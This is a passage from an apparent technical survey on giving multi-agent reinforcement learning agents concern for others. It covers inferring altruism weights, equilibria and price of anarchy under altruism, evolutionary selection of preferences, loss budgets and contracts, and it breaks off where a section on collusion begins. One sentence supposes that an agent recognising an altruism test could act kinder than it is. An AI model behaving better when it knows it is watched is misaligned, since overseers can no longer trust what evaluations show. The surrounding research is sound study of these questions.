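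Where the estimates work best depends on the term. Inequity aversion worked poorly in the policy update, with a total of 0 in Escape Room and 590 in Clean Up, because being ahead no longer reduced an agent's reward. Benevolence worked well in the policy update when groups were small. In larger groups, averaging over the other agents dilutes the effect of any one action, and the total fell to zero with twelve agents in Escape Room.

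Better information about others doesn't determine which agents should make sacrifices for the group. In Escape Room, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had each agent keep its own record of everyone's estimated returns across episodes, and value its own gains less if it had been ahead. With inequity aversion, the worst-off agent then gained 1.3 points per episode instead of losing 1, but the total fell to 13.1. The agents now shared the work but didn't agree on whose turn it was. In one five-agent group, each pulled the lever at the first step with probability 0.35. If they chose independently, exactly three would pull it 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 18% of the time, which matches the observed rate. For benevolent agents, replacing the private records with a shared record of true returns barely changed the total, from 13.52 to 13.49.

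Inequity-averse agents in Clean Up collected no apples when they saw only a small window of the map. The problem was the forecast rather than the reward estimates, which still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. With the same window, agents given the true rewards collected 573 apples, but they collected none once they used the forecast.

In all these tests, the same events were assumed to be worth the same to every agent. Mohamed and colleagues also ran Clean Up with apples worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. An agent that estimates others' rewards then judges every apple by what it would be worth to itself. The poorest agent still earned more when agents used estimates than when they used true rewards: 101 against 1 among benevolent agents, and 224 against 117 among inequity-averse ones. But no group took the different values into account, even when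 its agents could see them. The agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and so earned about twice as much. The test therefore can't show how much a wrong estimate would harm agents that would otherwise have acted on the right one. Estimating would be even harder if agents gained from entirely different events. For example, an agent rewarded for eating apples would judge that one rewarded for cleaning was earning almost nothing, even if it was earning a lot.

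Self-reference prevents false reports because the agents don't send any. To look poor, an agent would have to go without apples or eat them unseen. But the method still requires access to everything the other agents observe and do, and a rival company is hardly more likely to share that than its agents' rewards. Outside a simulator, an agent would have to use its own sensors to work out what another agent sees, which Mohamed and colleagues did not test.

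### Inferring concern from behaviour

An observer may also want to know how much an agent cares about others. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to agents that maximise their own payoff plus w times the average payoff of the others. The observer doesn't know what each agent wants for itself or the value of w, which can be negative for a hostile agent.

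Watching a single group usually doesn't show why one agent helps another. Suppose one cook keeps passing ingredients to a second, and the first loses 1 point while the second gains 2. The first cook may value the second's payoff at a weight above 1/2, or may just enjoy passing ingredients. Pairing the first cook with someone who has no use for ingredients can distinguish the two explanations, because a cook who passes them out of concern will stop.

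The same reasoning works in larger games. If an observer overestimates w by 0.1, subtracting a tenth of the others' average payoff from the agent's supposed tastes can cancel the error in one group. In another group, whose members want different things, that correction no longer fits. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that in a game with n players, an observer can determine every agent's w exactly, and its tastes up to a constant, if it sees n + 1 agents in two groups each. In a two-player game, that means three agents in three pairs. The proof assumes that the agents behave differently enough across the groups and have settled into an equilibrium in which better actions are more likely but mistakes still happen.

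Their practical method requires weaker assumptions. It first estimates the agents' policies, then searches for weights and tastes that would make those policies nearly optimal. In random three-player games, its error in estimating the weights was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Two existing methods, which used only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

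Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the inferred tastes to build an AI partner. They simulated three slightly hostile cooks who worked in pairs, and replaced one with this partner, set to a chosen level of altruism. With data from all three pairs, the partner's effect on the remaining cook closely matched that of a partner that knew the cook's true tastes. When the partner instead relied on tastes inferred with one of the existing methods, raising its intended altruism did not help the cook and sometimes made things worse. An agent that puts a high weight on others' welfare can still harm them if it is wrong about what they want.

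A designer can use the method to check whether training has produced the intended concern. The designer places the agent with varied partners, estimates w and compares it with the weight in the training reward. This is a better test than a record of cooperation, which a selfish agent can also build up. If the designer already knows the material payoffs, it is enough to vary how much a partner gains from help while keeping the partner's behaviour and what the agent gives up the same. If an agent gives up 1 point to give a partner 3 but not to give it 1.5, its weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. A selfish agent that helps only to get something back has no reason to respond to the change.

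Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know one another's payoffs, so the estimate can be wrong if the agent misjudges its partners. A caring agent with poor information may look indifferent or even hostile. Their model also gives each agent one fixed weight for all partners, so it doesn't cover inequity aversion or favouritism. They tested it only on simulated agents in small worlds, and the kitchen had 3,420 states. An agent that recognises the test could also act kinder than it is, though the result from Fickinger and colleagues suggests this is less likely if the agent has to give up something it values to be kind in the test.

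## Why kinder agents can have less predictable outcomes

Even if every agent has the intended prosocial weight and knows exactly how the others are doing, the designer may not be able to predict what the group will do. For example, a weight of 1/2 turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, in which nothing determines which agent gives way. A group becomes harder to predict if its game gains equilibria, if the gap between the best and worst equilibrium widens, or if a small change in the weight changes its behaviour a lot.

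Computer scientists measure the gap with two ratios. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. If the lowest possible total is 10 and the equilibria have totals of 12 and 25, the price of stability is 1.2 and the price of anarchy is 2.5. Both ratios count only material costs, so a prosocial weight affects them only by changing which states are equilibria.

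Most of the theory concerns congestion games, in which each agent chooses one or more resources, such as roads or servers, and a resource becomes slower or more expensive as more agents use it. An agent with prosocial weight w tries to minimise its own cost plus w times the sum of the others' costs.

### A bad state that only altruists keep

*Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) gives a small example that we can picture as two agents, each with a job to run. Each job needs either server A alone or any two of servers B, C and D.

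| Server | Cost to a single user | Cost to each of two users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 |
| B | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 3 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 5 |

The best arrangement is for one agent to use B and C and the other to use B and D. Each pays 7.5, for a total of 15, and neither gains by switching at any weight from 0 to 1.

In a worse arrangement, one agent uses A and has a delay of 10, while the other uses C and D and has a delay of 6. The total is 16. If the agent on A is selfish, it switches to B and C, which cuts its delay by 1.5 to 8.5. But this slows down C and adds 2 to the other agent's delay. An agent with a weight of w therefore stays on A if 2w is at least 1.5, that is, if w is at least 0.75.

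The switch would have raised the total to 16.5, but the other agent would then have moved from C to B, bringing it down to 15. Selfish agents reach the best arrangement because the first one to move ignores the harm it does. Agents with a high weight refuse to make that first move, so the second never follows.

Suppose each agent starts with one of its four options at random, and the agents then take turns switching to whichever option maximizes their own reward. If w is below 0.75, they always end with a total of 15. If w is above 0.75, they end with 16 half the time, depending on where the agent that moves second started. Raising w from 0.74 to 0.76 therefore adds an equilibrium, raises the price of anarchy from 1 to about 1.07, and makes the outcome depend on the random start.

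Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) give the general intuition in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*. An agent's move can harm many others, and an altruistic agent cares about that harm, so it will stay put in more situations, both good and bad. Concern can also make an agent leave a bad state, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting harms the partner. Whether concern adds or removes bad equilibria depends on whether moving away from them hurts or helps the other agents.

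### How far apart the best and worst equilibria can be

The simplest results are for linear costs, where each extra user adds the same amount to a resource's cost. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos proved in 2010 that if all agents have the same weight w, from 0 to 1, the worst equilibrium costs at most (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) times the optimum. Chen and colleagues proved that the best equilibrium costs at most 2/(1 + w) times the optimum.

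| Weight w | Limit for the worst equilibrium | Limit for the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

A game with three agents shows that the limit for the worst equilibrium cannot be lowered. For w = 1, the game has three large servers and three small ones. A large server costs each of its users twice the number of agents using it, and a small server costs each user that number. Each agent can use either one large and one small server, or the other two large servers and a different small one. If all choose the first option, nobody shares a server and each agent's cost is 3. If all choose the second, each large server has two users and each agent's cost is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9.

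If only one agent switches to the first option, it becomes the third user of a large server and the second user of a small one. Its cost falls by 1 to 6 + 2 = 8, but the others' combined cost rises by 1. At w = 1 these changes cancel, so the agent has no reason to switch. Selfish agents would switch one after another until each had a cost of 3.

The agents in this bad state are exactly indifferent between staying and switching, but the state doesn't depend on that. If the large servers cost 1.9 per user, switching lowers an agent's own cost by only 0.9 and still raises the others' cost by 1. Agents with a weight of 1 then strictly prefer to stay, and their cost is still almost three times the optimum.

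The limit for the best equilibrium comes from a quantity called the potential of the game, which is different from the potentials used in reward shaping. It changes by exactly as much as an agent's weighted cost whenever that agent switches. If a resource's cost equals its number of users, x, then its total cost is x², and its contribution to the potential is

(1 − w) × (1 + 2 + … + x) + w × x².

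The state with the lowest potential is an equilibrium because no agent can lower its weighted cost from there. The sum 1 + 2 + … + x is between half of x² and x², so the potential is between (1 + w)/2 times the total cost and the total cost. The state with the lowest potential therefore costs at most 2/(1 + w) times the optimum. At w = 1, the potential equals the total cost, so the optimum is an equilibrium.

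The gap can be far wider when agents split the cost of what they use. Suppose ten agents share a service that costs 15 in total, so each pays 1.5, although another service would meet all their needs for a total of 1. A selfish agent would switch to the cheaper service and pay 1, even if nobody joined it. But the nine others would then have to cover the 1.5 it had been paying. An agent with w = 1/2 counts that as 0.75, which is more than the 0.5 it would save, so it stays.

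With n agents, the group can get stuck with a service that costs up to n/(1 − w) times as much as the alternative. Chen and colleagues proved that no cost-sharing game of this kind has a worse case. For ten agents, the limit is 10 at w = 0, 20 at w = 1/2 and 100 at w = 0.9. At w = 1 there is no limit, because an agent that leaves alone never lowers the total cost, since the others still have to pay the whole bill for the old service. As w rises from 0 to 1, the limit for the best equilibrium with ten agents falls from about 2.9 to 1.

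All ten agents would gain by moving together. If they all have weight 1, they also rank every outcome the same way, so they would all accept a proposal that lowers the total. Concern for others therefore helps a designer who can propose a joint move or choose where the agents start, but it can hurt a designer who leaves them to find an equilibrium on their own.

### Where concern helps or makes no difference

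The worst case does not always get worse as w rises. The table gives the limit for the worst equilibrium in several kinds of game. For utility games, where agents maximise a payoff instead of minimising a cost, the table gives the best possible total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium.

| Game | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion game | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing, ten agents | 10 | 20 | No limit |
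| Utility game | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One resource per agent, linear costs, no randomising | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Agents can split their load, linear costs | 1.5 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Very many tiny agents, linear costs | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |

In a utility game, agents might choose where to build facilities. The total benefit depends on which facilities exist, and each new one adds less when more already exist. Each agent earns at least as much as its own choice adds to the total. Chen and colleagues found that the worst equilibrium can produce half the best possible total benefit, however much weight the agents give to others' interests.

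Concern does help when each agent needs just one resource and all can choose from the same list, but only if the agents don't randomise. Suppose n agents each pick one of n identical servers at random, and each agent's delay equals the number of agents on its server. The expected total delay is 2n − 1, while the optimum is n, so the ratio approaches 2 as the group grows. Picking at random is an equilibrium at every weight from 0 to 1, because all the servers look equally good to every agent. Concern gives the agents no way to settle who goes where. Agents in Escape Room had the same difficulty when they tried to share the job of pulling the lever.

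Concern also helps when agents can divide their load between resources. In one of Milchtaich's examples, three agents each send one unit of traffic along a short path or a long path, or split it between the two. Selfish agents send 90% along the short path, for a total cost of 9.69. As w, the weight on concern for others, rises to 1/3, they gradually shift the rest to the short path, and the total falls to its minimum of 9. Milchtaich proved that when costs are linear, every equilibrium at a given weight has the same total cost, and that this cost never rises as the weight increases.

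The same is true of traffic with very many drivers, each too small to affect the total. Theorists call such games non-atomic, and assume that an altruistic driver considers the rate at which extra traffic slows others down. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, and their trips take an hour. If drivers give the slowdown they cause others a weight of w, a fraction 1/(1 + w) of them take the second road. The average trip is then about 47 minutes at w = 1/2 and 45 minutes at w = 1, which is the lowest possible average.

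For a broad class of steeper cost functions, Chen and colleagues proved that the total cost in non-atomic games is at most 1/w times the optimum. Milchtaich corrected their claim that this limit is exact. For polynomial costs with no negative coefficients, the exact limit is 1/(w(1 − ln w)), which at w = 1/2 is 1.18 instead of 2. Under mild conditions on the costs, these games also have only one equilibrium traffic pattern at each weight w, and it changes continuously with w, so kinder agents are no harder to predict than selfish ones.

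The problem in the server example arises because agents have to make large, indivisible moves. Milchtaich found a condition that rules out this problem even when moves are indivisible. It must be possible to turn any arrangement into any other by moving agents one at a time, with the number of users on each resource never moving away from its final value. The server example fails this test. Going from the bad arrangement to the good one should leave the numbers on C and D unchanged, but every possible single move changes at least one of them. If a game passes the test, and each extra user of a resource adds at least as much to its total cost as the one before, then raising w from 0 towards 1 never makes the equilibria worse, and at w = 1 every equilibrium is optimal.

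### When more concern lowers everyone's payoff

The limits above compare equilibria with the optimum. In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, Milchtaich (2012) instead follows a single equilibrium as the weight gradually rises. If the equilibrium strategy changes continuously with the weight, the effect on the agents' total material payoff depends on whether the equilibrium is stable. A strategy is stable here if agents that switch one after another to a slightly different strategy lose on average. At a stable equilibrium, more concern raises the total payoff or leaves it unchanged. If agents would gain on average from every such switch, more concern lowers the total payoff.

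The Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has an unstable equilibrium in which each selfish agent hunts the stag with probability 1/3 and gets about 1.67 on average. Concern for each other at w = 0.2 lowers the probability in this equilibrium to 1/6 and each agent's average material payoff to 1.25.

But learning agents are unlikely to stay at this equilibrium, because it is a tipping point. Slightly more trust leads them to hunt the stag, and slightly less leads them to hunt hares. Lowering the tipping point from 1/3 to 1/6 therefore helps them reach the best equilibrium, as in Peysakhovich and Lerer's result, even though it lowers the payoff at the unstable one.

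Learners can settle at an equilibrium that does not meet Milchtaich's condition for stability. In a variant of rock–paper–scissors, a population in which above-average strategies become more common always approaches the same mixture of the three moves, as long as it starts with some of each. The average payoff of this mixture still falls from 0.07 to almost 0 as w rises from 0 to just under 1/2. The loss is small compared with the payoffs of a single round, which range from −2 to 3, but it shows that more concern can lower payoffs even when agents settle down.

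The stability result also doesn't rule out the trap in the server example, where neither arrangement changes gradually as w rises. The bad arrangement becomes an equilibrium at w = 0.75, and above that weight, an agent that switches away from it while the others stay lowers its own reward.

### Which equilibrium learners reach

If all agents have the same weight and move one at a time, each improving move lowers the potential, so they must eventually settle. If their weights differ, they may never settle. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2008) gives an example in which three selfish agents and one that cares only about the total delay choose between two identical servers. Each user of a server has a delay of 4, 8, 9 or 11 when the server has one, two, three or four users.

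With two agents on each server, the total cost is 32. The altruist then moves to the other server, because three agents with a cost of 9 and one with a cost of 4 bring the total down to 31. But a selfish agent on the crowded server can now cut its own cost from 9 to 8 by switching servers. That restores the two pairs, and the altruist moves again. The game has no equilibrium unless agents randomise, so agents that follow these incentives never settle. Hoefer and Skopalik also proved that this cannot happen with linear costs, whatever mixture of weights the agents have.

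Some learners keep changing their behaviour but still have no regret, meaning that in the long run no single fixed choice would have given them a better average reward against what the others did. Chen and colleagues proved that the limit of (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) also holds for the average cost of no-regret learners in linear congestion games, if they all have the same weight and measure regret by their weighted costs. A designer can therefore limit the cost without knowing which equilibrium the agents will reach, or whether they will reach one, but can't tell from the limit how far below it the cost will be.

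Exploration can help agents out of a bad equilibrium. In the server example with w = 0.9, an agent on A that tries B and C by mistake raises its weighted cost by only 0.3. Its partner's best reply then completes the move to the optimum. Leaving the optimum would take a mistake that raises an agent's weighted cost by at least 1.4. Agents that keep exploring, and make small mistakes much more often than large ones, will therefore spend most of their time at the optimum.

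In this example, the optimum is also the state with the lowest potential. Milchtaich proved that in any game with a potential, the total at the lowest-potential state never gets worse as w rises towards 1. More concern is therefore safe if learners reliably find that state. But many reinforcement learning agents explore less as training goes on, and they may stop exploring before leaving a bad equilibrium.

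In experiments with trained agents, outcomes can change sharply and can differ between runs. In Commons Harvest, a small increase in how much Willis and colleagues' agents shared nearly doubled the group's total. In Cleanup, the pairs that Wei and colleagues trained with an inequality penalty shared the cleaning in some runs but not in others. Selfish learners also vary between runs, as Devlin and Kudenko's pairs did when they received no bonus, so this variation counts against an other-regarding term only if it is larger than it would be without the term.

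None of these experiments shows whether the spread of outcomes grows with the weight. Chen and colleagues also knew of no systematic real-world study of whether altruism improves or worsens the outcomes of such games.

### From the worst case to a real group

The rise from 2.5 to 3 compares the worst game for selfish agents with the worst game for altruistic ones, which may be different games, so it doesn't show what happens to one group when its designer raises w. If the large servers cost 2 per user, selfish agents leave the bad state and only agents with a weight of 1 stay in it. If the large servers cost 1 per user, like the small ones, agents at every weight can get stuck, at a total cost of 2.5 times the optimum. In any one game with finitely many choices, the total cost at the worst equilibrium without randomising can change only in jumps as the weight rises, and it may go down as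 well as up.

The numbers also don't carry over to worlds like Cleanup and Harvest, which are not linear congestion games. Agents there act over hundreds of steps and can see and respond to what others do. The same mechanism might still apply, in which an agent sticks with a poor arrangement because changing it alone would hurt the others first. For example, if one agent has to stop cleaning the river before another will take over, a caring agent may keep cleaning even when the other could do the job better.

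For linear congestion games, the theory is not a strong argument against concern for others, because the worst case rises by only a fifth while the limit for the best case falls by half. Cost sharing is more worrying, because the worst case grows without limit as w approaches 1. A designer who knows which kind of game the agents face can use these results to judge whether a high weight is risky. Otherwise, the designer can train many groups from different starting points, at several weights including 0, and compare how widely material payoffs vary at each weight. Testing only one weight could miss a threshold like the one at 0.75, and starting every group from the same behaviour could miss an equilibrium that groups with other starting points would reach.

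## When some agents do not share the preference

A designer who sets the reward of every agent in a group can give them all the same concern for one another. Once agents from other makers can join, some members may have no such concern. Suppose ten agents with a prosocial weight of 1 each play one Prisoner's Dilemma against every other member, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They always cooperate, so each earns 27 points. If a selfish agent replaces one of them, it earns 45 points and the other nine earn 24 each.

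The nine prosocial agents are still much better off than the members of an all-selfish group, who earn 9 each. The prosocial agents lose this advantage only when six of the ten are selfish. But in every mixture, the selfish agents earn more than the prosocial ones, which matters if agents that earn more become more common.

### How selection removes concern

Suppose companies copy the agents that earn more, so that each type's numbers grow in proportion to its average payoff. In a large population whose members meet at random, selfish agents go from 1% to a majority in nine rounds of copying, and to 97% in twelve. By then the average payoff per game has fallen from almost 3 to about 1.1, which can happen even if no company wants it.

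Users can have the same effect. Suppose two users each choose a prosocial or a selfish agent to play one game for them. The users face the Prisoner's Dilemma themselves, and each does better with a selfish agent whatever the other chooses. If a company lets users adjust the weight its agents give to others' rewards, the users have a reason to set it to zero.

### When agents can see one another's preferences

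Economists study such selection with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines material payoffs, and payoffs determine which preferences spread. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone has it, any rare newcomer with a different preference gets a lower payoff.

*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews this work and shows that which preferences survive depends heavily on whether others can see them. In one example, two agents fish in the same lake, and an agent that puts in effort x while its partner puts in y earns (10 − y/2)x − x². Two selfish agents each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. A spiteful agent, which puts a weight of −1/2 on its partner's payoff, raises its effort to 4.52, and a selfish partner that knows this cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful agent then earns 16.02 and its partner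 14.98. Because the spiteful agent earns more than the 16 that selfish agents earn with each other, a selfish population cannot keep spiteful agents out when preferences are visible.

The only stable weight in this game is −0.2. Two agents with that weight earn about 15.6 each, which is less than two selfish agents earn and well below the 16.7 they could each get if both held back. If each agent's effort instead makes the other's more productive, so that the payoff is (10 + y/2)x − x², the stable weight is 1/3. Each agent then earns 46.9, compared with 44.4 for selfish agents. Visible concern survives here because it leads the partner to work harder too.

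The Prisoner's Dilemma shows a similar contrast. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with w = 1/2 does the opposite of its partner, so if it sees that its partner is selfish, it cooperates and gets 0. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the same agent does what its partner does, so it defects against a selfish newcomer and both get 2. Among agents with w = 1/2, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. If they cooperate, each gets 3 from the others, so the newcomer earns less than they do and cannot spread. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) likewise finds that evolution can favour preferences that make it rational to reciprocate, even in a game played once.

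With AI agents, the signal may be which product a user has chosen. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who cannot see each other's preferences but can see who uses a moral AI, so the choice commits the user to a way of acting. The signal has to be hard to fake, because in the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a selfish agent that passes for one with w = 1/2 earns 4, more than the agents it imitates.

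### When preferences are hidden

If nobody can see an agent's preferences, those preferences cannot influence how a partner treats it. Concern for others then only makes the agent give up payoff. Alger reports that selfishness is stable against every preference that would make an agent act differently, provided that the population is very large, its members meet at random, and mild mathematical conditions hold.

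The result changes if agents tend to meet others of their own kind. Let σ be the probability that a rare newcomer meets another newcomer of the same type. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rare defector among unconditional cooperators earns 5(1 − σ) + σ on average. At σ = 1/2 that is 3, the same as the cooperators earn. Keeping out newcomers that defect only occasionally is harder and requires σ to be at least 2/3.

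Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preference evolution would select under these conditions. Their answer is an individual they call homo moralis, who values playing strategy x against a partner's strategy y at

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x),

where π is the material payoff and κ is the degree of morality, from 0 to 1. The second term is what the individual would earn if everyone acted as it does. For example, against a cooperator, defecting really earns 5, but would earn 1 if both defected. With κ = 3/4, defecting is therefore worth 5/4 + 3/4 = 2, and cooperating is worth 3.

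The stable degree of morality is κ = σ. A rare newcomer that plays x meets its own kind with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is (1 − σ) × π(x, y) + σ × π(x, x), where y is what residents play. Residents with κ = σ already play the strategy that maximises this payoff, so a newcomer cannot do better by playing anything else. If agents meet at random, σ is 0 and the stable type is purely selfish. Homo moralis therefore offers no protection in an open market where any agent may meet any other.

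Alger and Weibull (2012), the working version of the paper, applies the theory to the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used here, homo moralis defects if κ is at most 1/4 and cooperates if it is at least 2/3, the same thresholds as for the prosocial weight. In between, it randomises, and at κ = 1/2 it cooperates with probability 2/3 and earns about 2.6. Agents with w = 1/2 can also reach this outcome, but they have two other equilibria in which one agent exploits the other, so a pair of homo moralis agents is easier to predict.

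The difference is larger in a Stag Hunt where hunting a hare earns 1 whatever the partner does and a joint stag hunt earns each agent 2. Both agents hunting hares remains an equilibrium at any prosocial weight, as in the training game that Peysakhovich and Lerer used. A Homo moralis agent, however, considers what would happen if both hunted the stag, and with κ above 1/2 it always hunts the stag.

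Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, dispute that evolution favours morality over ordinary altruism. In some games that meet the theorem's conditions, homo moralis has no equilibrium. It then counts as stable only because the definition requires it to out-earn newcomers "in all equilibria", which is trivially true when there are none. Akdeniz and colleagues tried to fix this by letting individuals randomise. In their example, if homo moralis imagines everyone taking the same action, altruists earn more than it does whenever the two behave differently. If it imagines everyone using the same probabilities, newcomers cannot beat it, but each of its equilibria is also an equilibrium for altruists. Its remaining advantage is that it can have fewer equilibria, as in the two games above.

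A designer who relies on this theory has to control who meets whom, for example by having agents deal mainly with others of the same make. The agents then lose whatever they could gain from dealing with other makes. Letting agents choose their partners also makes meetings less random, but they may not choose the kindest ones. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), language-model agents with different moral types and physical abilities chose whom to invite as a partner. Those who cared mainly about kin invited agents who returned favours more often than they invited agents who cared about everyone.

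### Learning from varied partners

An agent might do better with unfamiliar partners if it has trained with many kinds of partner. Madhushani and colleagues tested this using their agents with social value orientations ranging from competitive to strongly altruistic. They froze these agents and trained a new learner against them to maximize its own reward. They tested the learner with partners it had never met, including steady cooperators, steady defectors and versions of tit-for-tat.

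In the Stag Hunt, the learner cooperated with cooperators and mostly defected against defectors. A learner trained only with selfish agents always defected. In Chicken, training with varied partners taught the learner to give way to defectors and exploit cooperators. The table gives average scores with the unfamiliar partners, scaled so that the best agent in each test scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

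| Game | Learner trained with varied agents | Learner trained with selfish agents | The selfish agents themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Variety clearly changed the learner's behavior, but it raised the score above both alternatives only in the Stag Hunt, and only by 0.02. With three training runs per setting, a gap that small could easily be chance.

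The Prisoner's Dilemma result matters most for a mixed group. In that game, the varied agents, including the kind ones, ignored what their partners did, so the selfish learner did best by defecting against all of them. It then kept defecting against unfamiliar partners that would have rewarded cooperation.

### Kindness that depends on the partner

The obvious remedy is to make an agent's concern conditional, for example by setting its prosocial weight to 1 while its partner cooperates and 0 otherwise. If the two play repeatedly, this can work like tit-for-tat. Over 100 rounds, a steady defector earns 104 points against a tit-for-tat player's 99, but two tit-for-tat players who face each other earn 300 each, so selection no longer favours the defector.

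For reciprocity to work, the designer has to ensure that agents meet repeatedly, recognise one another and can tell cooperation from defection. Even then, if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3, until another mistake changes the pattern. In a larger group, it may also be impossible to stop helping one member without hurting the rest. If an agent in Cleanup stops cleaning because one neighbour never helps, there are fewer apples for all the others too.

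*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) used a conditional reward of this kind during training. The training partner's reward included the learner's payoff only when the learner had recently cooperated. This taught the learner to cooperate, but not to make its cooperation depend on what its partner did. Over 100 rounds against a steady defector, the learner scored 9.9 and the defector 70.3, which means the learner still cooperated about 60% of the time. A designer who wants an agent to stop cooperating with defectors should probably train it with some defectors as well as with partners that reward cooperation.

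### Cooperating within a loss budget

Roman and colleagues' main proposal limits how much an agent can lose by being kind. This limit, or budget, is measured against the safe value, the most an agent can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the safe value is 1 per round, which the agent gets by defecting. Cooperating with a defector brings 0, a loss of 1, so an agent with a budget of 0.1 can cooperate with probability 0.1. If its partner responds well and the agent earns more than 1, it adds the surplus to its budget. One round of mutual cooperation yields a surplus of 2, enough to offset the loss from being exploited twice.

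The agent decides what to do by considering two possible partners. One does it as much harm as possible, and the other will cooperate more in future if the agent cooperates now. The larger the budget, the more weight the agent gives to the second partner. Roman and colleagues also proved that, when partners do reciprocate, the loss from this cautious start stops growing after a while, so it is negligible in a long interaction.

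The agents were trained on a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs scaled to 1, 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Over 100 rounds, each agent earns 75 if both always cooperate and 25 if both always defect. "Trusting" agents are those trained with the conditional reward.

| Group | Score with its own kind | Score against a selfish learner | Selfish learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Trusting | 55.2 | 9.9 | 70.3 |
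| Budget starting at 0 | 34.1 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| Budget starting at 1 | 45.4 | 24.7 | 26.1 |

Selfish newcomers would spread among trusting agents, because a newcomer earns 70.3 from them while they earn 55.2 with one another. Newcomers would not spread among agents with a budget, which earn more with one another than a newcomer earns from them. Starting with a budget of 1 gains an agent 11 points with others that share the preference and loses it less than 0.2 against a selfish learner. A company therefore has a selfish reason to use agents with a budget, which makes them less likely to disappear through selection. However, they earn less with one another than trusting agents do.

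The method requires the designer to know the safe value and to have a clear test for cooperation. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that both are harder to find in larger environments. The budget also protects an agent only from earning less than the safe value, not from getting an unfair share. In Cleanup, an agent that can count on no help from the others may have a safe value close to zero. It could do all the cleaning for a few apples and still appear to gain from the relationship.

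### Binding contracts

Contracts change the agents' payoffs but leave the agents selfish. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets one agent propose a rule for transferring reward between agents, which takes effect only if all of them accept. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the rule might require a defector to pay the other player 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2.5 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 2.5 instead of 0. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does. Two selfish agents would sign, because they get 3 each with the contract and 1 each without it.

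Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the available contracts are varied enough, agents maximise their total reward in every equilibrium without empty threats. The result holds for any Markov game whose state all agents can see. The contracts don't require agents to have any concern for others, so there is none for selection to remove. If a newcomer refuses to sign, everyone returns to the original game.

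However, the gains may go to one agent. The others will sign as long as they do no worse than they would without a contract, so the agent proposing the contract can keep all the gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer could require the other player to transfer 2 units of reward. The proposer would then end up with 5 and its partner with 1, the same as the partner would get under mutual defection. A designer can cap transfers to make the split fairer, but this may lower the total reward. Letting several agents make proposals can also lower it, because an agent may then act to strengthen its bargaining position before another makes an offer.

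In experiments with two, four and eight agents, the contracts gave agents reward for each piece of waste they removed in Cleanup, and took reward away when they picked apples from sparse areas in Harvest. Ordinary training often failed to find good contracts in the harder cases, so Christoffersen and colleagues first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then let them learn which ones to propose and accept. The groups did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in two-agent Harvest, where the agents had so much space that there was hardly a dilemma.

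These worlds were simpler than the originals. They had no fining beam, and the agents received the most useful facts directly, such as the position of the nearest waste. The designers also wrote the form of each contract by hand and let the agents settle only how much reward to transfer. They already knew that cleaning and sparse apples mattered, which is much of what a designer hopes an other-regarding term will let agents discover for themselves. In the experiments, the program changed the rewards automatically, so no agent could break a contract. Outside a simulator, a contract needs someone to observe what the agents did, as well as the shared currency and enforcement that any exchange of rewards requires.

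## Collusion when outsiders are left out of the sum

An other-regarding term usually covers only the agents a designer trains together, so outsiders get no weight. In a market, sellers can help one another by keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Collusion is coordination among agents that benefits them and harms outsiders, so this counts as collusion even if the sellers never make an agreement.

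### Two firms that care about each other

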